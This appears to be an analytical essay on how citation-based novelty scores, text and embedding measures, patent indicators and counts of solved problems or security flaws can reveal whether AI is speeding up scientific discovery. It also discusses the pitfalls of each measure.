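Many new ideas join two older ones, and a reference list often reveals which. Uzzi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2013), in *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, took every pair of journals that a paper cites and counted how many papers that year cited both. They then shuffled the citations, as in the random networks that serve as a baseline for the disruption index, and counted again. A pair's score is

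z = (actual count − average count after shuffling) / standard deviation of the shuffled counts

If 50 papers cite both journals, and the shuffled networks give an average of 80 with a standard deviation of 10, then z is −3 and the pair is rarer than expected by chance. In 1980 the chemistry journal *Tetrahedron* scored 21.55 with *Experientia*, a conventional pairing, and −17.67 with *Life Sciences*, an unusual one. The 10th percentile of a paper's pair scores measures its novelty by capturing its more unusual pairs, and the median measures how conventional its pairs typically are.

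Across 17.9 million papers, those that cited mostly conventional pairs of journals and a few unusual ones were the most likely to be highly cited. About 9 in 100 of them were among the most cited 5%, compared with 2 in 100 papers that were neither conventional nor unusual by these scores. As a check, Uzzi and colleagues confirmed that pairs of journals from the same discipline score higher than pairs from different disciplines, but this only shows that the score detects papers that cross disciplines.

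Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, counted only pairs of journals that no paper since 1980 had cited together, and gave more weight to distant pairs. They measured distance by comparing the company two journals keep. In their example, papers cite journal 1 together with journal 3 three times and with journal 5 five times. They cite journal 2 with journals 3, 4 and 5 six, two and three times. The cosine similarity of these two lists is

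(3 × 6 + 0 × 2 + 5 × 3) / (√(3² + 5²) × √(6² + 2² + 3²)) = 33 / 40.8 = 0.81

so a paper that cites journals 1 and 2 together for the first time gains 1 − 0.81, or 0.19 points. A new pair with no such company in common would add a full point. In 2004 Winfried Denk and Heinz Horstmann described a way to image brain tissue by putting a slicing machine inside an electron microscope. Their paper cited 19 journals, which make 171 pairs. Nine pairs were new and added up to 5.79, enough for the top 1% of the field. Of the articles published in 2001, 89% scored zero.

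Because this score is a sum, it tends to rise with the length of the reference list. A paper that cites 30 journals instead of 19 has 435 journal pairs instead of 171, so it is more likely to include a new pair by chance. An AI tool that suggests extra references could therefore raise a paper's score even if the paper contains no new idea.

### New words and phrases

In *Tracing the Endless Scientific Frontier in Publication Text*, Arts, Melluso and Veugelers (2023) used text instead of references, arguing that references record what a paper builds on rather than what it contributes, and that unusual combinations of references overlap with interdisciplinary work. In *Beyond Citations* (2025), they processed the titles and abstracts of 75 million papers from 1901 to 2023, using older texts as a baseline vocabulary. For each paper, they counted the words, noun phrases, word pairs and noun-phrase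 pairs that no earlier paper contained.

One measure of a paper's influence adds up 1 + u for every new term the paper introduces, where u is the number of later papers that use the term. If a paper introduces two terms, and 40 later papers use one and 3 use the other, it scores (1 + 40) + (1 + 3) = 45. The word "positron" first appeared in 1933, and 96,988 later papers have used it.

Arts and colleagues dropped every term that occurs in only one paper, which removes typing errors and ideas that nobody took up. It also makes even their count of new terms depend on later papers. A phrase from late 2023 counts only if another paper used it before their data ended a few weeks later, so the latest years look less inventive than they will once more papers are added. This could easily hide a real acceleration at the end of the series.

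### Distance from earlier work

The third approach turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares embeddings by cosine similarity. Arts and colleagues define a paper's distance as 1 minus its similarity to the closest paper from the previous five years. If the three closest papers have similarities of 0.90, 0.84 and 0.80, the distance is 0.10. Other analysts average the distances to several neighbours, which gives 0.15 in this example. The 1983 paper that introduced simulated annealing, a search method inspired by cooling metal, ranks in the top 1% by distance.

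This measure is awkward for detecting an acceleration in research because the closest paper tends to be closer as more papers appear. If someone else had published a paper with a similarity of 0.93 the year before, the distance in the example would drop to 0.07, although the paper would be the same. A doubling of the literature can therefore make all papers look less original.

### How well the scores match human judgment

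*Novelty and Impact of Economics Papers* (2025) distinguishes direct validation, which compares novelty measures with expert ratings or peer review, from the more common indirect validation, which compares them with citations or other novelty scores. Arts and colleagues used a form of expert judgment when they compared Nobel Prize papers, which probably introduced important ideas, with literature reviews, which mostly summarise old ones. In *State of the Art of Novelty Indicators*, Shibayama, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked 2,226 authors about one of their own papers. They also compared Nobel-winning papers with others from the same journal and year.

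The table gives odds ratios from these tests. A ratio above 1 means that papers with higher scores were more likely to get the rating or the prize. In the two survey columns, the ratio is for a one-standard-deviation rise in the score.

| Measure | Author calls the paper novel | Author calls its information hard to replace | Nobel-winning paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare journal pairs | 1.17 | 1.32 | 1.39 |
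| New phrases | 1.13 | 1.20 | 2.52 |
| New pairs of phrases | 1.13 | 1.37 | 5.60 |
| Reuse of new phrases | 1.11 | 1.20 | 2.72 |
| Embedding distance | 1.33 | 1.17 | 1.36 |

The survey correlations are weak. If authors called half of all papers novel, a paper scoring one standard deviation above average would have a 57% chance of being called novel with an odds ratio of 1.33, and a 53% chance with an odds ratio of 1.13. Scores like these cannot be used to judge single papers, though averages over thousands might be informative. Two other versions, Uzzi and colleagues' original score and counts of single new words, had no clear link to authors' ratings of novelty.

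The two tests also rank the measures differently. Embedding distance ranks first when compared with authors' ratings and last when compared with the Nobel committee's choices. One likely reason is that prizes go to work that became influential, and influential work introduces terms that others adopt. Authors' ratings are also flawed, because people judge their own papers generously and only 9.3% of those invited replied. Shibayama and colleagues advise using several measures together, and note that existing ones are poor at finding papers that contradict the mainstream.

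All the papers in the survey came out in 2019 or earlier, so any link between unusual text and new ideas held for text that people wrote without ChatGPT.

### Novelty in papers that use AI methods

Ding and colleagues, whose results on creativity scores drew partly on citations, also reported novelty separately. They compared 697,551 papers that use or develop AI methods with 430,165 that do not, all from 2004 to 2024, and adjusted for field, year and team size, among other things. AI papers were 16.1 percentage points more likely to be in the top tenth of their field for rare journal pairs. They were 5.0 points more likely to introduce a phrase that at least one later paper reused. The advantage depended on what the researchers did with AI:

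| Type of paper | Top tenth for rare journal pairs | Introduces a reused phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Applies an existing AI model | +19.1 points | +2.3 points |
| Adapts a model to a problem in another field | +12.0 points | +10.2 points |
| Develops AI methods | +10.3 points | +7.3 points |

The largest effect is the weakest evidence, because a biologist who uses image-recognition software on cells has to cite both computer science and biology. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that this alone may explain much of the effect. The result for phrases avoids that problem but is less robust. Before the adjustments, AI papers were slightly less likely than others to introduce a new phrase that was later reused (20.6% against 22.4%). People who modify a neural network also tend to name it, and the name counts as a new phrase whether or not the modification matters.

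The result for journal pairs is compatible with Hao and colleagues' finding that AI papers cluster in fewer topics, because many papers can make the same unusual combination.

### Are papers becoming more alike?

In *More of the same?*, Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026) kept sample sizes fixed so that growth in the literature would not by itself produce more matches between new and earlier papers. They searched CORE, a large open-access collection, for eight topics, including astrophysics, machine learning and psychology. For each topic and each year from 2015 to 2025, they compared 300 papers (26,400 in all) with 3,000 from the previous five years. They split the texts into overlapping 160-word passages and looked for pairs with a cosine similarity of at least 0.84. To count as a match, a pair also had to share at least six distinctive terms, but no five-word sequence and no author, so matches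 were more like paraphrases than copies.

From 2015 to 2020, an average of 0.43% of a paper's text matched earlier work. By 2025 it was 1.34%, or 3.1 times as much (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 3.5). A quarter of the papers from 2025 had at least one match. The share rose in all eight topics, and it nearly doubled in a second database, Europe PMC. Few of the matches were paraphrases of cited work. Matched pairs of papers rose from 290 in 2015 to 1,310 in 2025, but pairs in which the later paper cited the earlier one rose only from 27 to 36.

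The rise began in 2021, before ChatGPT, so language models cannot have started it, though they may have sped it up. Database rankings may also have influenced it, because Doron-Arad and Mossel took the first search results rather than a random sample. The increase remained when they tested for changes in topic, publisher and paper length.

Papers may be repeating ideas as well as phrasing, which would be more worrying. To test this, the researchers had AI models summarise each matched passage in at most 20 words and judge whether two summaries made the same point. They found 139 such pairs in 2025, compared with about 26 a year from 2015 to 2020. However, they searched only among passages that had already matched. Two groups publishing the same idea in 2016 might have worded it too differently to match, whereas in 2025 an AI model might have given both papers the same standard phrasing. The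 count of repeated ideas would then rise even if papers repeated ideas no more often than before. Comparing summaries of randomly chosen passages would avoid this problem.

As with disruption scores, average novelty can fall while discovery speeds up. If a field doubles its output while the share of papers with something new in them falls from 50% to 40%, the number of such papers still rises by 60%.

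A smaller study, Safari and Babaei's *Research Novelty in Information Systems Journals After ChatGPT* (2026), measured the distinctiveness of 13,847 abstracts from 2020 to 2025 by how far each was from its ten nearest predecessors. After 2022, papers whose first authors worked in countries where English is not dominant became less distinctive relative to the rest, by 0.18 standard deviations, or about 7 percentile points. They had previously scored 0.20 standard deviations higher than the rest, so the gap nearly closed.

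This may be because authors who work in a second language leave more of the wording to AI, but Safari and Babaei did not observe who used AI. The result was also no longer statistically clear among the 1,079 authors who published both before and after. Safari and Babaei rescaled the scores to the same average every year to cancel the effect of a growing literature, so the study cannot show whether the field as a whole became less original.

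### Breaks in 2.5 million full texts

Bekkerman and colleagues tested the broadest set of text measures so far. They used 1.25 million arXiv papers in computer science, mathematics and physics and 1.22 million health and life science papers from PubMed Central, an archive of full texts. For each field and measure, they fitted

value = b₀ + b₁ × (year − 2015) + b₂ × max(0, year − 2022)

where b₁ is the yearly trend up to 2022 and b₂ is how much the slope changed afterwards. They counted a break as significant if a change that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

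About 7% of the words tested changed substantially in frequency: 796 surged, 71 rose and then dropped, and 199 declined, including plain words such as "good" and "happen". The changes were largest in computer science and smallest in mathematics. On arXiv, the use of twenty surging words rose about as much in the body of papers (131%) as in abstracts (128%).

They also tracked nine broader features of the papers, such as length, variety of vocabulary, diversity of topics and number of figures. With five fields, that makes 45 tests, and 15 were significant:

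| Field | Changes of slope after 2022 |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | None |
| Physics | Papers stopped getting longer and stopped gaining figures; the density of scientific terms rose more slowly |
| Computer science | Vocabulary per paper grew faster; reference lists grew more slowly; topics converged more slowly |
| Health sciences | Papers, reference lists and numbers of tables and figures grew faster; wording converged faster |
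| Life sciences | Reference lists and numbers of tables and figures grew faster; wording converged faster |

Bekkerman and colleagues conclude that language models have not yet transformed science. A third of the tests found breaks, which is more than their phrase "limited detectable breaks" might suggest, but the breaks do not form the pattern that a general transformation would produce. Those in physics are slowdowns, and they link the one in paper length to a correction after rapid growth during the pandemic. Most of the others are in biomedicine, where the annual growth of reference lists rose from 0.9 to 2.6 items in the health sciences and from 1.2 to 3.1 in the life sciences. Bekkerman and colleagues suggest that biomedical researchers have begun to search the literature with AI. If so, measures based on journal pairs will be least reliable in those fields.

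### Boilerplate that looked like a loss of diversity

Topic diversity in the health and life sciences appeared to fall faster after 2022, as chatbots spread, but this break, the most alarming one, was largely an artefact. Bekkerman and colleagues measured diversity by treating each paper as a distribution over the terms it uses and computing the Jensen–Shannon distance between random pairs of papers. This distance is 0 for papers that use the same terms equally often and 1 for papers with no terms in common.

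The researchers found that many of the most common terms came from standard statements about licences, data, ethics and authors' roles, which biomedical journals increasingly require. A small amount of such text has a large effect on the measured distance between papers. If two papers have no terms in common, and journals then add the same boilerplate to both until it makes up a tenth of each, the distance falls from 1 to √0.9, or 0.95. This fall of 0.05 is about three times the fall of 0.016 in computer science over the whole decade.

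After Bekkerman and colleagues removed 105 boilerplate terms, most of the decline disappeared and neither field had a significant break. Some evidence of a faster fall remained in the health sciences, but it depended on 2025 alone. The filter also removes phrases such as "statistical analysis" and "study design", so it could hide a little real convergence in methods.

Diversity fell most clearly in computer science, but the decline was almost linear from 2015 onwards and slowed slightly after 2022. A boom in one subject caused it. "Large language models" was not among the thousand most common terms in 2015 but ranked 21st in 2025, while "deep learning" rose from 152nd to 31st. When many researchers move into a new area, average diversity falls even if they make many discoveries there. Analysts can reduce this effect by measuring diversity within each subfield and holding the subfields' shares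 constant.

These results and those of Doron-Arad and Mossel can both hold because the two measures respond to different things. The 2025 papers in *More of the same?* formed 7.2 million pairs with earlier papers, and only 1,310 pairs matched, about one in 5,500. If matching halved the distance between the papers in each matched pair, the average distance over all pairs would fall by only 0.0001. An average over random pairs can detect a change in a whole field's direction, but it barely moves when the number of very similar papers grows.

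The tests also have little power because each series has only eleven yearly values, three of them after 2022. In the life sciences, the data could not rule out an extra fall in diversity of 0.004 by 2025, about a quarter of computer science's fall over the decade. More importantly, the data stop at the end of 2025, before the strongest research agents appeared and before most of the surge in mathematics papers. The finding of no breaks in mathematics text therefore covers only the period before the field's output doubled.

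### How AI writing distorts the scores

An embedding reflects both the content and the style of a text. If many authors have the same model polish their abstracts, the embeddings of papers with different ideas may move closer together. Analysts could measure this effect with Nakajima and Mizuno's collection of old abstracts and AI rewrites. The rewrites should contain the same ideas as the originals, so any change in their average distance from earlier work would come from style. Analysts could then subtract that change from the trend, although they would need to repeat the test for every major new model.

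The opposite error is to mistake odd wording for a new idea. If a paper mill's software turns "artificial intelligence" into the tortured phrase "counterfeit consciousness", the first paper to contain it would get credit for introducing a new term, and later papers from the same software would count as reuse of that term. Doron-Arad and Mossel warn that a distinctiveness score would be easy to game if anyone made it a target. An author could ask a chatbot for unusual phrasing.

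The choice of embedding model also affects the results. In the survey by Shibayama and colleagues, one version of embedding distance had an odds ratio of 1.33 for novelty, while another had 1.07, too weak to distinguish from chance. Models that account for a word's context did better than those that give each word a fixed meaning. Analysts should compute a whole series with one model, because switching partway through could create an artificial break in the trend. They should also repeat the calculation with a second model to check whether the trend holds.

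### Waiting for later authors to reuse an idea

Anyone can coin a new phrase, but other authors will usually adopt it only if they find it useful. Arts and colleagues counted about 27 million new noun phrases since 1901, most of which appeared in only a few later papers. Papers that reused a phrase were about 45 times as likely to cite the paper that introduced it as similar papers that did not reuse it. Still, only a small minority of the papers that reused a phrase cited the original, so text can reveal influence that citation counts miss.

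In the survey, reuse was no better than first appearance at predicting what authors thought of their papers. The main argument for using it in 2026 is that it is harder to fake, but the survey could not test this because its sample predates ChatGPT. Twice as many papers will produce roughly twice as many reuses, so analysts should count reuse as a share of later papers. They should also require reuse by several unrelated groups and exclude general vocabulary, which language models spread by themselves.

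Wang and colleagues counted a new journal pair only if another paper reused it within three years, so anyone using their method could not finish scoring a paper from 2026 until the end of 2029. Waiting for citations can take even longer. Denk and Horstmann's paper did not reach the most cited 1% in biology until 2012, eight years after publication.

A shorter window would be a reasonable compromise. Analysts could count the phrases that at least five unrelated groups reuse within twelve months of their first appearing, then compare that count with those for earlier years. Phrases from July 2026, when mathematics output was already surging, could be fully scored in the summer of 2027. Such a short window favours fields that publish quickly, so each field would need to be compared with its own past.

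## Patent indicators

A patent gives its owner the right to stop others from using an invention, usually for 20 years from filing. In return, the owner has to publish how the invention works. An examiner also has to agree that the invention is new and not obvious, and applicants pay fees and usually a lawyer. These requirements make patents harder to mass-produce than papers or unusual phrases. Patents also cover companies that publish little else. Their main weakness as a sign of acceleration is that they appear late.

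### When a change in 2026 would show

Patent applications are usually published 18 months after filing, although in the United States, applicants who file nowhere else can keep an application secret until the office grants the patent. Data on grants and citations take longer, because examination often takes two years or more and citations from later patents build up over the following decade.

Suppose AI began to speed up invention on 1 January 2026 and inventors immediately filed patent applications for the results. The table shows when analysts could see the change. The last two rows assume that analysts compare published applications instead of waiting for grants.

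| Indicator | First sign | Complete for 2026 filings |
|---|---|---|
| Worldwide number of applications | November 2027, if the usual annual report keeps its schedule | November 2027 |
| Text of applications | July 2027 | Mid-2028 |
| Grants, and stock-market reactions to them | Mostly 2028 or later | 2030 or later |
| Similarity to applications from the following year | July 2028 | Mid-2029 |
| Similarity to applications from the following ten years | July 2037 | Mid-2038 |

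These dates are optimistic, because most research takes months or years to produce anything worth patenting.

The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 illustrates the delay in patent data. *Accelerating GenAI patenting activity*, from WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, counts patent families, which group applications for the same invention in different countries. Published families about generative AI grew by about 45% a year from 2017 to 2023, then doubled from 18,862 in 2024 to 37,808 in 2025. WIPO attributes the jump to research and commercial interest that followed ChatGPT. ChatGPT drew wide attention within weeks, but its effect took more than two years to appear fully in patent data. These patents are also on generative AI itself, so they do not show whether inventors used AI to make discoveries.

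### What the filing figures show

| Count for 2025 | Number | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications worldwide | 3.9 million | +6% |
| International applications | about 275,900 | +0.7% |
| Applications by innovators in India | 105,163 | +37.5% |
| Applications in the United States | lowest since 2019 | −9% |
| Published generative-AI families | 37,808 | +100% |

Patent applications worldwide grew in 2025 at the fastest rate in nearly a decade, according to WIPO (2026), but a few countries account for much of the recent growth. India's increase, reported in Xinhua's *Global patent filings hit record high in 2025, China leads* (2026), works out at about 29,000 applications, or roughly an eighth of the worldwide increase. In 2024, according to WIPO's *Patents highlights*, applicants in China filed at least 153,072 more applications than in 2023, nearly nine-tenths of that year's worldwide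 increase. Growth this concentrated seems to reflect national policies and business habits more than a general speed-up in invention.

International applications, which let an applicant seek protection in many countries through one filing, grew by an average of only 0.1% a year between 2020 and 2025, according to WIPO's *Patent Cooperation Treaty Yearly Review 2026* (2026). The 9% fall in US applications comes from *US Patent Applications Plunge After Years Of Growth* (Davis, 2026), an article about a January 2026 report. Recent applications were not yet public then, so the report may have counted applications published in 2025, in which case the fall would mostly reflect filings from mid-2023 to mid-2024.

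None of these totals records whether AI helped with an invention or with the patent application. Through 2025, they showed no growth close to arXiv's 40% a year, although the strongest research agents came later.

### Why companies file, and why they don't

A single company can change a country's figures. The Japanese investment group SoftBank had 2,985 generative-AI patent families by the end of 2025, nearly all filed in 2023. Japan's total rose from 398 published families in 2023 to 3,835 in 2025. Without SoftBank, it would have roughly doubled instead of growing almost tenfold.

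According to Dunn's *Masayoshi Son's inventor complex*, SoftBank's chief executive, Masayoshi Son, told investors in June 2023 that he had come up with about 600 ideas for inventions with ChatGPT's help. TelecomTV's *In the quest for AI immortality, Son also rises* puts the total at 630 in eight months and says that Son had staffed five offices to file the patents. This campaign probably led to many of SoftBank's filings, though neither article traces individual patents to it. If so, AI did raise the number of patents, but by helping one enthusiast produce ideas that may or may not work.

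Companies also file overlapping patents to block competitors or to have something to trade in a legal dispute. Governments raise the count by paying people to file. In 2021 China's patent office told local governments to phase out such subsidies by 2025.

The number of patents granted depends on how quickly and strictly a patent office examines applications. GAO's *U.S. Patent and Trademark Office* (2026), by the auditors of the US Congress, reports that the office cut its backlog of unexamined applications from about 838,000 in January 2025 to 756,000 in August 2026. It did so partly by requiring examiners to review more applications, while also reducing their training. Over that period, examiners made about 82,000 more first decisions than the office received new applications. Clearing a backlog can therefore raise the number of grants even if invention has not sped up.

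Other companies file very few patents. OpenAI held only 35 patent filings worldwide in late 2025, while Google's parent company had 1,083 families in generative AI alone. WIPO takes this as a sign that OpenAI relies on trade secrets and speed. If AI makes research much faster, an invention could be obsolete before its patent is granted. Secrecy may then become more attractive, and patent counts could fall even as research speeds up.

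### AI drafting and the rules on inventors

Language models can now draft most of a patent application, which lowers the cost of filing on minor ideas. According to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference: AI Can Draft Your Patent. It Can't Sign It*, US rules still require a person to sign nearly everything sent to the patent office and certify that they have made reasonable inquiries. An AI system cannot sign or hold the account needed to file. Someone is therefore supposed to read each application, though they could sign without doing so.

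There is little good evidence on how AI affects patent quality. *Towards Automated Quality Assurance of Patent Specifications* (2025) found more structural defects in 80 AI-generated patents than in 80 human-written ones. The sample is small, the paper was written by employees of a company that sells patent software, and a badly structured patent can still describe a good invention.

Patents also do not identify inventions made with AI, because only people can be inventors. A US appeals court confirmed this rule in 2022, after the computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to name an AI system as an inventor. In February 2024, the US patent office told examiners to ask whether a person had contributed significantly to an AI-assisted invention. It withdrew this guidance in November 2025 and now treats generative AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment (Golan, Cowles and Chaclas, 2026, *Submitting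 Ideas To AI Platforms May Affect Patent Rights*).

The US rule changed a few weeks before arXiv's growth jumped, so a rise in US filings in 2026 could come from faster invention or from companies filing on inventions they had previously thought too dependent on AI. Comparing US filings with those in countries whose rules stayed the same would help separate the two. Golan and his coauthors also ask whether typing an invention into a consumer chatbot counts as making it public. Companies that worry about this may file earlier, which would bring applications forward without adding inventions.

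### Similarity to earlier and later patents

Citations can help distinguish important patents from trivial ones, but they are erratic. In 2002 the US patent office granted a five-year-old boy a patent on a method of swinging on a swing. By 2018 the patent had 11 citations, many of them added by examiners and some from patents on proteins that bind to DNA.

Kelly, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run*, used the text of more than nine million US patents from 1840 to 2010 instead. They looked for patents that differ from earlier ones but resemble later ones, in four steps:

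1. For each word in a patent, compute its share of all the words in that patent.
2. Multiply that share by log[P / (1 + W)], where P is the number of earlier patents and W is the number of those that contain the word. This gives more weight to rare words.
3. Compute the cosine similarity of each pair of patents, using the word weights from the time of the older patent.
4. Divide the sum of a patent's similarities to later patents by the sum of its similarities to patents from the previous five years.

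The weights in step 3 matter because important terms become common. Nikola Tesla's 1888 motor patent was among the first to use the phrase "alternating current". Tens of thousands of later patents used it, so the phrase would get a low weight if the weights were calculated as of 1990.

The following numbers are invented.

| | Similarity to four earlier patents | Sum | Similarity to six later patents | Sum | Importance |
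|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patent X | 0.05, 0.10, 0.05, 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40, 0.30, 0.35, 0.25, 0.10, 0.10 | 1.50 | 5.0 |
| Patent Y | 0.35, 0.40, 0.30, 0.45 | 1.50 | 0.30, 0.40, 0.35, 0.25, 0.40, 0.40 | 2.10 | 1.4 |

Patent Y has more in common with later work, but it also closely resembles what came before, so it scores lower.

Kelly and colleagues tested the text score on about 250 historically important patents. On average, these ranked above 74% of all patents by text and 54% by citations. After adjusting for year of issue, the averages were 78% and 75%, so most of the text score's advantage came from comparing patents across different periods. The score also missed some famous inventions, ranking pasteurisation and Morse code in the bottom fifth. However, it gives earlier information than citations. Among similar patents, a rise from the median score to the 90th percentile predicted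 20–25% more citations in later years.

A sudden rise in filings can distort the score. If there were twelve later patents instead of six, with the same mix of similarities, X would score 10 and Y 2.8. Kelly and colleagues subtract each year's average score, then count the patents in the top tenth across the whole period as breakthroughs. Subtracting the average does not correct for the doubling, because the gaps between scores double too. X would be 3.6 points above the average of the two patents instead of 1.8, so more patents would pass a fixed threshold. This would create a false peak among patents filed just before the surge, since those filed afterwards have more predecessors as well as more successors. Using average similarities instead of sums avoids this problem.

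Booms in one technology are harder to correct for. Published patent families on large language models rose from 881 in 2023 to over 14,100 in 2025, so almost any language-model patent from 2022 will resemble thousands of later ones. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge the same difficulty with software patents.

AI drafting could add a further error. If patent lawyers began using the same models in 2024, their applications would differ in style from earlier, human-written ones and resemble later, AI-written ones, a pattern that produces a high score. Scoring old patents before and after an AI rewrite would show the size of the error, as it would for papers.

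### New terms in patents

*Natural language processing to identify the creation and impact of new technologies* (Arts, Hou and Gomez, 2021) looked for words, phrases and pairs of words that no earlier US patent contained. It measured influence by counting the later patents that reused them, with the same formula that Arts and others later applied to papers. For example, 3,238 later patents reused "finfet", a type of transistor.

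Text measures and citations were tested on two groups of patents. One group had links to honours such as the Nobel Prize. The other had been granted by the US office but rejected by both the European and Japanese offices, and probably contained little that was new. New pairs of words, and the reuse of those pairs, identified both groups better than the other text measures or citations did.

Longer documents contain far more keyword pairs. The average patent has 61 different keywords, which form 1,830 pairs (61 × 60 / 2). If an AI system padded it to 122 keywords, it would have 7,381 pairs, about four times as many. Patents introduced 119 new pairs on average, but the median was only 16, mostly because a few patents were extremely long. An article on the legal website Mondaq warns that AI drafting can add technical content that the inventor never supplied, and some of that content would count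 as new. Analysts can reduce the effect of length by using the share of a patent's pairs that are new, or by counting only pairs that several unrelated companies reuse.

### Market value, families and links to papers

The economist Leonid Kogan and colleagues estimated the value of patents in 2017 from how share prices moved when the US office granted them. In simplified form, their estimate is

value per patent = (R × M) / [(1 − p) × N]

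where R is the part of the company's share-price return that analysts attribute to the patents, M is the company's market value, p is the probability that investors had already given to the grant, and N is the number of patents the company received that day. As an invented example, suppose a company worth $100 billion receives four patents, R is 0.02% and p is one half. The patents together add $20 million to the share price, but investors had already priced in half their value, so they are worth $40 million in total, or $10 million each.

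This measure covers only companies with publicly traded shares, so it misses start-ups, universities and governments. It also rises with the stock market. If enthusiasm for AI tripled the company's market value, the same 0.02% would make each patent worth $30 million. A patent can also be valuable because it blocks competitors, even if it adds little knowledge. Kelly and colleagues found that patents at the 90th percentile of their importance score were worth only 0.23–0.47% more than patents at the median.

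Filing in several countries is a simpler sign of value, because applicants must pay for each one. Only about 9% of the generative-AI families published in 2025 had appeared in two or more jurisdictions. The number of these international families rose 71%, from 1,931 in 2023 to 3,297 in 2025, while the total number of generative-AI families doubled between 2024 and 2025 alone. Some of the newest families will be filed in more countries later, so the gap should narrow. A count of international families is still a safer way to detect an acceleration than a count of all patents, because cheap drafting does not remove the fees for filing abroad.

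Patents also cite scientific papers, so the time between a paper and the patents that cite it can show how quickly research reaches industry. If AI helps companies apply discoveries sooner, this lag should shrink. The citations also give some indication of a patent's value. *Standing on the shoulders of science* (Watzinger, Krieger and Schnitzer, 2021) found that US patents building directly on science were on average 26% more valuable than others in the same technology.

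The usual calculation subtracts the year of each cited paper from the year of the patent application, but growth in the number of papers can shrink this gap even if inventors are no faster at using research. Suppose a paper is equally likely to receive a patent citation at any age from two to six years. With a constant number of papers, the average age of a cited paper is 4 years. If the number of papers grows 40% a year, the average falls to about 3.4 years, because more of the available papers are recent.

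Analysts could instead start from the papers and count how many from each year are cited in a patent application filed within three calendar years. For papers from 2026, that count would be complete in mid-2031. A count is better than a share here because a surge in minor papers would lower the share even if industry used more research than before.

### The materials laboratory study

In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), released a paper that seemed to settle much of this. It described an unnamed American company that had given an AI tool to 1,018 materials scientists, one group at a time in random order. Scientists with the tool supposedly discovered 44% more materials, filed 39% more patents, and used more new technical terms in their patents. The press covered the paper widely, and the prominent MIT economists Daron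 Acemoglu and David Autor praised it.

In early 2025 a computer scientist who knew the field questioned whether the laboratory and its data were real. The two economists took these concerns to MIT, which announced in May that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and asked arXiv to withdraw the paper. MIT did not explain what it had found, citing student privacy rules.

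The study had the features that economists look for, including random assignment, a large sample and several outcomes that all supported the same conclusion, but these don't help if the data are unreliable. Readers could not look up the patents because the paper did not identify the company. Patents should otherwise have made the claim unusually easy to check, since each published application has a number, a date and named inventors.

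## Counting solved problems, broken records and other checkable results

Patents, citations and unusual phrases all come from documents, which are weaker evidence of discovery once they are easy to write. Analysts can avoid much of this problem by deciding in advance what to track. They can record when each problem on a list of open problems is solved, or follow the record on a single task, such as training a certain model to a certain accuracy. Writing more papers about a conjecture does not by itself settle it, and outsiders can check each advance.

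For a list, a simple measure is

solution rate = problems solved / (problems still open × years)

If 100 problems are open and people solve two in a year, the rate is 2%. Dividing by the number of open problems matters for short lists because, at a constant rate, the number solved each year falls as the list shrinks.

METR's study of discovery rates, published on 14 August 2026, collects many such series. Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush gathered every public record of discoveries they could find in software security, mathematics and algorithms. They marked January 2026 as the point after which AI might have a visible effect, a date they chose for concreteness rather than estimated from the data. They measured the overall pace of discovery, whether or not AI was credited, so their method also covers people who work faster with AI's help. AI agents collected and analysed the data, and Cunningham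 and Rush warn that mistakes probably remain.

### Software vulnerabilities

Counts of security flaws rose most sharply. The table gives METR's figures for cURL (a tool for transferring data), OpenSSL (an encryption library), the Firefox browser and Microsoft's products. The fourth column assumes that the pace so far in 2026 continues for the rest of the year.

| Software | Flaws in 2025 | Flaws in 2026 | Yearly pace compared with 2025 | Share marked as AI finds |
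|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 11 times | 46% |
| cURL | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8 times | 42% |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8 times | 11% |
| Microsoft | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5 times | 1.3% |

The US National Vulnerability Database, which covers all software, added as many entries by early August as in all of 2025, about 1.7 times the 2025 pace. Flaws marked as involving AI account for little of the rise at Firefox and Microsoft, but the marks don't reliably show who used AI. On cURL, 14 of the 15 marked flaws were marked because the finder worked for an AI security company, not because anyone described how the flaw was found.

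Many of the extra flaws may be trivial, so it helps to count only those that matter. METR found that more severe categories also grew, but generally by less. The number of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited grew even less. A US government list of these was on course to exceed its 2025 total, but by a much smaller margin than the full catalogues. In VulnCheck's figures, the ratio of exploited to known flaws fell by about a quarter in the first half of 2026.

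Counting only the more serious flaws does not always make a surge look smaller, so the filter's effect is worth checking. The numbers are small, but cURL's flaw count rose from 9 in 2025 to 36 in 2026. Low-severity flaws roughly tripled, from 7 to 22, while more serious ones rose from 2 to 14. AI-marked finds were mostly low-severity and made up only 3 of those 14.

Whether a flaw has been exploited is also an imperfect measure of how valuable it was to find. If AI helps programmers find and repair a flaw before attackers learn of it, the discovery was useful, but the flaw never joins the list of exploited flaws.

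### Speed records

METR followed seven series on algorithms and saw no clear change in slope in any. Two of the series cover integer programming, which means finding the best plan when some quantities must be whole numbers.

| Series | What it measures | Recent history |
|---|---|---|
| nanoGPT | Time to train a small language model | Little progress from January to August 2025, regular gains since |
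| CIFAR-10 | Time to train an image classifier to 94% accuracy | An AI system cut the 2.59-second record by about 23% |
| Stockfish | Strength of a chess program on fixed hardware | About 50 rating points a year since 2013 |
| Gurobi | Speed of a commercial integer-programming solver | Gains of 13%, 8.6%, 13.1% and 0.6% in 2022–2025 |
| MIPLIB | Best known solutions to a library of integer programs | Largest waves of improvements in late 2019 and early 2020 |
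| Hutter Prize | Size of a compressed extract from Wikipedia | No new record since October 2023 |
| Matrix-multiplication exponent | How fast the work grows with the size of the matrices | A fall of only 0.0024 since 2010, all from human proofs |

The evidence against an acceleration comes mainly from four of these seven series. Of the other three, Gurobi's has no data for 2026, and the Hutter Prize and the matrix exponent change so rarely that a year without a record is normal. Stockfish is the most convincing of the four. A third party plays every development version 20,000 times against the same fixed opponent, and the results show no change in the rate of improvement. Stockfish's developers credit a language model with one change, which made the program 0.6% faster.

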